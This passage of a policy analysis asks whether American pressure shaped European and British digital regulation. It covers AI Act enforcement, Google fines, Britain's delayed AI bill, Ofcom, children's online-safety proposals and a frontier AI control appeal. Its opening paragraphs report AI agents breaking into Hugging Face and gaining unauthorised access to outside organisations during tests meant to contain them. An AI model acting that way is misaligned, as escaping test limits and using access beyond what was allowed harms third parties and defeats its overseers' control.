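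Two incidents in the summer made the questions more urgent. During security tests, OpenAI's agents, programs that act with little human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. On 11 September Regnier told the companies to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

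By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name the companies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

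Lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act covers these accidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission can answer that the Act calls for developers to evaluate the most powerful models before their first release, so it must apply to some extent in the laboratory. That argument supports questioning a company about its safety procedures more strongly than it supports fining the company over an accident with a model that nobody in Europe could yet use.

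Like 4chan's dispute with Ofcom, this one is about the law's reach, but it involves no speech claim. Asking whether an agent can escape from a test has no effect on what a chatbot tells its users. The questions about monitoring are somewhat closer to speech, because a company may have to examine conversations to detect misuse, and people who know that may stop asking about sensitive subjects. A recall would affect speech far more, because if the Commission withdrew a popular model, even over a security failure, millions of Europeans would lose a tool they use to read and write.

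### AI companies that ask for rules

Meanwhile, some in the industry have started asking for regulation at home. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at leading AI companies told Politico in June 2026 that the Trump administration's improvised controls were more damaging than anything Joe Biden had proposed. The government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. The executives wanted a formal framework so they would know the rules in advance.

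Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more specific in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, when he called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before their release. Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation* says the organisation would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The White House preferred a pledge. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed one on 29 September, promising to keep their AI in check, but that it has no legal force.

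Executives who ask for binding tests before release can hardly object in principle when the EU requires developers to test their models. They could still object to the details, the cost and the trouble of satisfying two regulators. Hassabis was not endorsing the AI Act, and a company can want one predictable American regulator and still think the European rules are badly written.

An American testing body would also face a legal challenge that the AI Office does not. If the body could block a model's release, the developer could argue in an American court that the government was stopping speech before it was heard, which the First Amendment almost never allows. A narrow test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would have a good chance of surviving that challenge, but a test for "ideological bias" would be much harder to defend.

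## Has the pressure changed European and British rules?

American pressure has delayed some European decisions, and it may have helped keep Britain's promised AI bill out of Parliament. There is little evidence that it has changed what the Digital Services Act or the Online Safety Act requires. Britain and the EU have since proposed stricter rules for children, which will mostly affect American companies.

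American pressure could lead legislators to repeal, postpone or narrow a rule, a regulator to reduce or delay a fine, a government to drop a bill, or a company to change its conduct. Timing alone proves little, because American officials complained so often in 2025 and 2026 that almost any European decision came soon after a complaint. An official or a document that ties the decision to Washington is much better evidence, especially if no other explanation is as good. Even then, the officials who made the decision may have been worried about tariffs rather than accusations of censorship.

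### The Google fine of September 2025

The clearest European example is a competition case. Since 2021 the European Commission had been investigating whether Google used its advertising tools to favour its own ad exchange, the marketplace where websites sell advertising space. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, planned to announce a penalty on Monday 1 September 2025, and the Commission told Google so the Friday before, but the planned announcement did not take place. Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025), in *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*, reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had opposed it and that the US Justice Department had suggested a delay.

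Three people with knowledge of the matter linked the European Commission's delay in fining Google over adtech to an expected cut in US car tariffs, according to Foo (2025), in *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties*. The Commission had just proposed to scrap EU tariffs on American industrial goods and expected Washington to lower its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% in return. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) also cites fears that Trump would derail the trade deal.

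The Commission denied that Šefčovič had intervened and said that "no decision has been taken", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*. The latter was formally true, because the commissioners adopt such decisions together and had not yet adopted this one. Crofts (2025) reported in *Šefčovič says 'procedures exist for a reason' after blocking EU's Google fine* that Šefčovič called using internal procedures "nothing out of the ordinary", which sounds more like a defence of the intervention than a denial. The other evidence comes from unnamed officials, but several newsrooms found people who gave much the same account.

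The Justice Department's role is harder to interpret. Gail Slater, who ran its antitrust division, reportedly wanted to keep the European case against Google separate from the trade talks. Her division was suing Google over the same advertising business and had won a ruling against it in April, so she had no obvious reason to want the European case to fail.

The delay lasted four days, and on 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, its second-largest competition fine according to Macfarlanes' *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*. Reuters' sources had expected a modest penalty, so there is no sign that American pressure reduced it. The Commission also did not wait for the lower car tariff, which Washington formally introduced later that month anyway.

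Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, called the delay an alarming precedent. A trade commissioner had held up a competition case for reasons unrelated to competition, and the next delay could be longer. But MLex found opinion in Europe divided, with some people considering a pause sensible when whole industries feared tariffs.

In 2025 the Commission said Google might have to sell part of its advertising business, but a year later it still had not ordered a sale. It had first asked Google to propose a solution, and a ruling by an American judge then created another obstacle, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026). The administration's lawyers had asked the court to make Google sell its ad exchange, so the ruling was not pressure from the administration.

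### Other delays in Brussels

Macfarlanes describes a longer delay before the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, also during trade tensions. The Commission seems to have delayed another Google penalty in the summer of 2026. A German news report from July, *EU verschiebt Google-Strafe aus Rücksicht auf Trump* (2026), said it did so out of consideration for Trump.

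The Commission imposed that €890 million fine on 23 July "after long hesitation", according to Tageblatt's *EU trotzt Trump und verhängt Millionen-Strafe gegen Google* (2026). At the time, the existing American tariffs were about to expire and Washington was preparing new ones, Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports. The next day, Trump threatened the EU with tariffs, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026).

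All these fines concerned competition. A delay under the Digital Services Act would be better evidence of the free-speech argument's effect. The one report of such a delay came in July 2025, when the *Financial Times* wrote that the Commission had stalled its decision on X while it tried to finish the trade talks. The Commission fined X that December, more than four months after the two sides had agreed the outline of a deal. It had never proposed the $1 billion fine that newspapers had predicted, so the much smaller final figure is not evidence of a concession.

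The European Commission has continued to enforce the Digital Services Act. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, record a €200 million fine in May 2026 on Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, over its assessment of the risk of illegal products. In October the Commission opened a case against the Dutch travel site Booking over fraud involving fake holiday homes. These cases could suggest that the Commission now prefers targets that won't upset Washington, though its designation of ChatGPT in August is evidence against this. The Commission has yet to decide the cases about Grok and about misleading posts on X, which would test its independence much more than the Booking case.

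The Commission has also abandoned the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It announced the withdrawal in February 2025, at almost the same time as JD Vance's speech in Paris, so the speech is very unlikely to have caused it. The official reason was that the Parliament and the member states were unlikely to agree. Both American and European companies had lobbied against the directive, which makes it hard to attribute the withdrawal to American pressure. The same is true of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act that European manufacturers also wanted to delay.

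German politicians are considering both limits on moderation and new powers to restrict accounts. A bill introduced in October 2026 would take away a social network's protection from liability if it voluntarily looks for legal content as well as illegal content. American critics of moderation might welcome that, but the bill is not law, and a national parliament cannot override an EU regulation. In the same month, the German cabinet approved a draft law that would let courts order platforms to suspend accounts.

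### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. In February 2025 the *Guardian*, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. That June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The government was then in a long dispute with musicians, writers and the House of Lords over the use of creative work to train AI.

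The explanation had changed again by the autumn of 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

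John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position", Breese reports. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed books risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but no law forbids it from training models. A bill could also regulate models that companies train in California and sell in Britain, which Narayan's argument does not address.

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has taken a stronger interest in AI safety. On 30 November he called for international agreement on four safeguards, including independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. He wants to conclude a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which describes his plans, mentions a cyber security bill but no AI bill.

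A government might well choose an international agreement over a national law because it feared Trump's reaction, or because it thought a British law would have little influence on American AI laboratories. The reports from early 2025 make American pressure a plausible cause of the first delay, but the later delays have other explanations. No minister or reported source said the government feared an accusation of censorship.

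### Two declarations in Paris

In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which called for AI to be open, inclusive and ethical. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It denied that it was following Washington. In his speech at the summit, Vance had instead criticized excessive regulation.

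Britain, unlike the United States, did sign a second text in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promised to develop a common framework for testing the most powerful models, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers promised to build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training. The text sets no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

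The new declaration covers the security risks that Britain had found missing in 2025, which makes the official explanation for its earlier refusal more believable. Britain may still have refused partly to please Trump, at a time when it was hoping for a trade deal, but 21 months later it was willing to sign without the United States.

### Apple's encrypted backups

Britain's clearest concession to Washington was on surveillance. In January 2025 the government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users outside Britain. The next month, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers. American officials objected that a foreign government was demanding Americans' private data.

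In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. She said the agreement would protect Americans' constitutional rights and civil liberties. But within weeks newspapers reported that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. The British government does not comment on such orders.

If those reports are right, American pressure protected Americans but not people in Britain. The case was unusually easy to settle because ministers could replace a secret order without asking Parliament, but they would need new legislation to exempt American forums from the Online Safety Act. Privacy and speech overlap here, but the order did not require Apple to remove anything.

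### Has Ofcom held back?

Ofcom has been careful about how far its powers reach. It suspended its inquiry into Kiwi Farms after the forum blocked British visitors, and it said during the Grok affair that X did not have to restrict what people in other countries saw. Those positions follow from the Online Safety Act, which is concerned with people in Britain, so they don't show that Ofcom was afraid of Washington. The unpaid fines are better evidence that Ofcom's power is limited than that it is reluctant to use it.

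Ofcom imposed all its fines on 4chan after the site sued it in Washington, and it has kept opening cases since. In September 2026 it fined the provider of the pornography site Xgroovy £730,000 over age checks and an unanswered information request, and began investigating Aylo over age checks on Pornhub (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). In October it opened its first formal investigation of Meta.

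The best argument that American pressure has made Ofcom hold back is that by the autumn of 2026, a year after first fining 4chan, it had not asked a court to block the site. But British law, too, requires a strong case for blocking a site with a large amount of lawful speech. Ofcom has refused to release its internal briefings on jurisdiction over American platforms, so outsiders cannot rule out that diplomacy influenced its decisions.

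### New rules for children

British ministers repeatedly said in 2025 that their online safety laws were not up for negotiation with Washington, and the Commission said the same about its digital rules. Such statements are easy to make, and a government may make them while quietly delaying a case. The laws that both have proposed since then are better evidence of whether the pressure has had an effect.

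Britain announced its plan to ban under-16s from social media in June 2026. Ministers don't need another Act of Parliament to do this, because the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* already lets them restrict children's access to services. Apart from TikTok, most of the social networks that British teenagers use are American. Britain had an example in Australia, whose ban took effect in December 2025, and the House of Lords had voted for a British ban in January 2026.

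In September the government went further and announced legislation that would require apps used by children to block nudity. Companies that make devices and operating systems would have to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Apple and Google would bear much of that duty, because their software runs nearly every smartphone in Britain.

The Commission proposed its KIDS Act in the same month. Under the proposal, children under 15 could not open their own accounts on social networks or video-sharing services. A parent or guardian could set up a limited account for a child of 13 or 14, with controls such as a daily time limit, but younger children could not have one. App stores would have to support EU-certified age-checking tools.

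The proposal also covers chatbots, including companion apps. Their makers would have to avoid designs that imitate human relationships in ways likely to make children emotionally dependent. By default, a chatbot could not keep a child's past conversations for later use, and children under 13 could use one only through parental controls. The Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law, and they may change it a great deal.

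These plans raise a more serious speech problem than the fine on X did. A 14-year-old who wants to post about politics would need a guardian's help, and adults may have to prove their age. American judges have blocked several state laws that restrict children's access to social media. An American who objects to the KIDS Act on free-speech grounds could therefore cite good precedents, although many American parents and legislators want similar rules.

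A government retreating from platform regulation would be unlikely to exclude millions of children from American services, though London and Brussels might have proposed even stricter laws without the American threats. The Commission has softened its tone more than its policy. In September Henna Virkkunen played down the gap between European and American rules, according to AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026).

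### Who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models?

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an international appeal for tighter control of the most powerful AI models. Less than three weeks earlier, the United States had urged G20 governments to avoid new AI rules.

The launch text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission:

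- **EU members:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain.
- **Other European countries:** Iceland, Moldova and Norway.
- **Countries elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.
- **European Commission:** its president, Ursula von der Leyen.

Only eight of the EU's 27 members had signed the appeal at its launch, though news reports often say that the EU backed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 signatory countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain's absence led to calls for Burnham's government to join.

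The signatories want companies to adopt safety procedures that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance.

The text is not binding. It has no deadline or penalty and does not specify who would make the tests mandatory. It commits von der Leyen to little that the AI Act doesn't already require. For a country without such a law, signing was a political promise that a later government could ignore.

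The appeal still shows that American arguments against new rules had not persuaded many of Washington's allies. It challenged American companies less than it may appear to, because some of them were also worried about the pace of development. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reports that, five days before the launch, von der Leyen said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The appeal does not mention disinformation or hate speech, so it gives almost no basis for a free-speech objection.

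### Backlash in Europe

American pressure may also have strengthened the case for relying less on American companies. In June 2026 the Commission presented a plan for "technology sovereignty", meaning Europe's ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In cloud computing, that mostly means depending less on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold about 70% of the European market.

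The idea is older than the dispute over speech. Mario Draghi warned in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the EU depended on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products and services. Later events made the risk seem more immediate. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court. Trump's threats over Greenland in January 2026 caused more alarm.

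The visa bans are relevant because Emmanuel Macron condemned them as an attack on Europe's digital sovereignty. But politicians who fear that Washington could switch off a hospital's computers have a strong reason to buy European technology regardless of Marco Rubio's views on censorship. Backlash over speech therefore plausibly influenced the sovereignty plan, but probably only a little. If European governments move their contracts to local suppliers, American companies could lose much more than the €120 million that X was fined.

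Polls suggest that politicians would gain little by giving way to American pressure. In a 2025 YouGov survey for campaign groups that favour tougher enforcement, more people in France, Germany and Spain said the EU was too lax with large technology companies than said it was too strict. In Britain, YouGov found that about seven in ten adults supported the new age checks shortly after they took effect, though most doubted the checks would work.

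People who want stricter enforcement may not be willing to accept economic harm for it. A German car worker might support a fine on Google but still want the Commission to wait until the tariff on German cars has fallen. The four-day delay in 2025 could have suited that worker.

### How strong is the evidence for each effect?

An effect is listed in the table as documented if a named official or several separate reports tie it to American pressure. It is plausible if the timing or a single report suggests a link but other explanations are about as good, and unsupported if little or nothing connects it to that pressure.

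| Claimed effect | Grade | Main evidence | Was speech the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day delay of Google's advertising fine, September 2025 | Documented | Several reports citing officials, despite the Commission's denial | No, competition and tariffs |
| Delay of Google's €890 million fine, July 2026 | Plausible | Press reports of hesitation | No, competition and tariffs |
| Delay of the decision on X, 2025 | Plausible | One newspaper report | Partly, because the case was under the DSA |
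| Smaller fines for Google or X | Unsupported | Earlier press estimates only | No |
| Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, 2025 | Unsupported | Timing, but the speech came too late to cause it | No, liability for harm |
| Postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties, 2026 | Plausible | American lobbying, but also strong European demand | No, cost and late standards |
| Britain's failure to introduce an AI bill | Plausible | Labour sources on the first delay only | No, alignment and growth |
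| Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, February 2025 | Plausible | The United States refused too, but for different reasons | No |
| Narrower British order to Apple, 2025 | Documented | Gabbard's announcement and later press reports | Mainly privacy |
| Restraint by Ofcom towards American sites | Unsupported | No request to block 4chan, but many new cases | Possibly |
| Repeal or narrowing of the DSA or Online Safety Act | Unsupported | None; both regimes have continued or expanded | Yes, this was the main demand |
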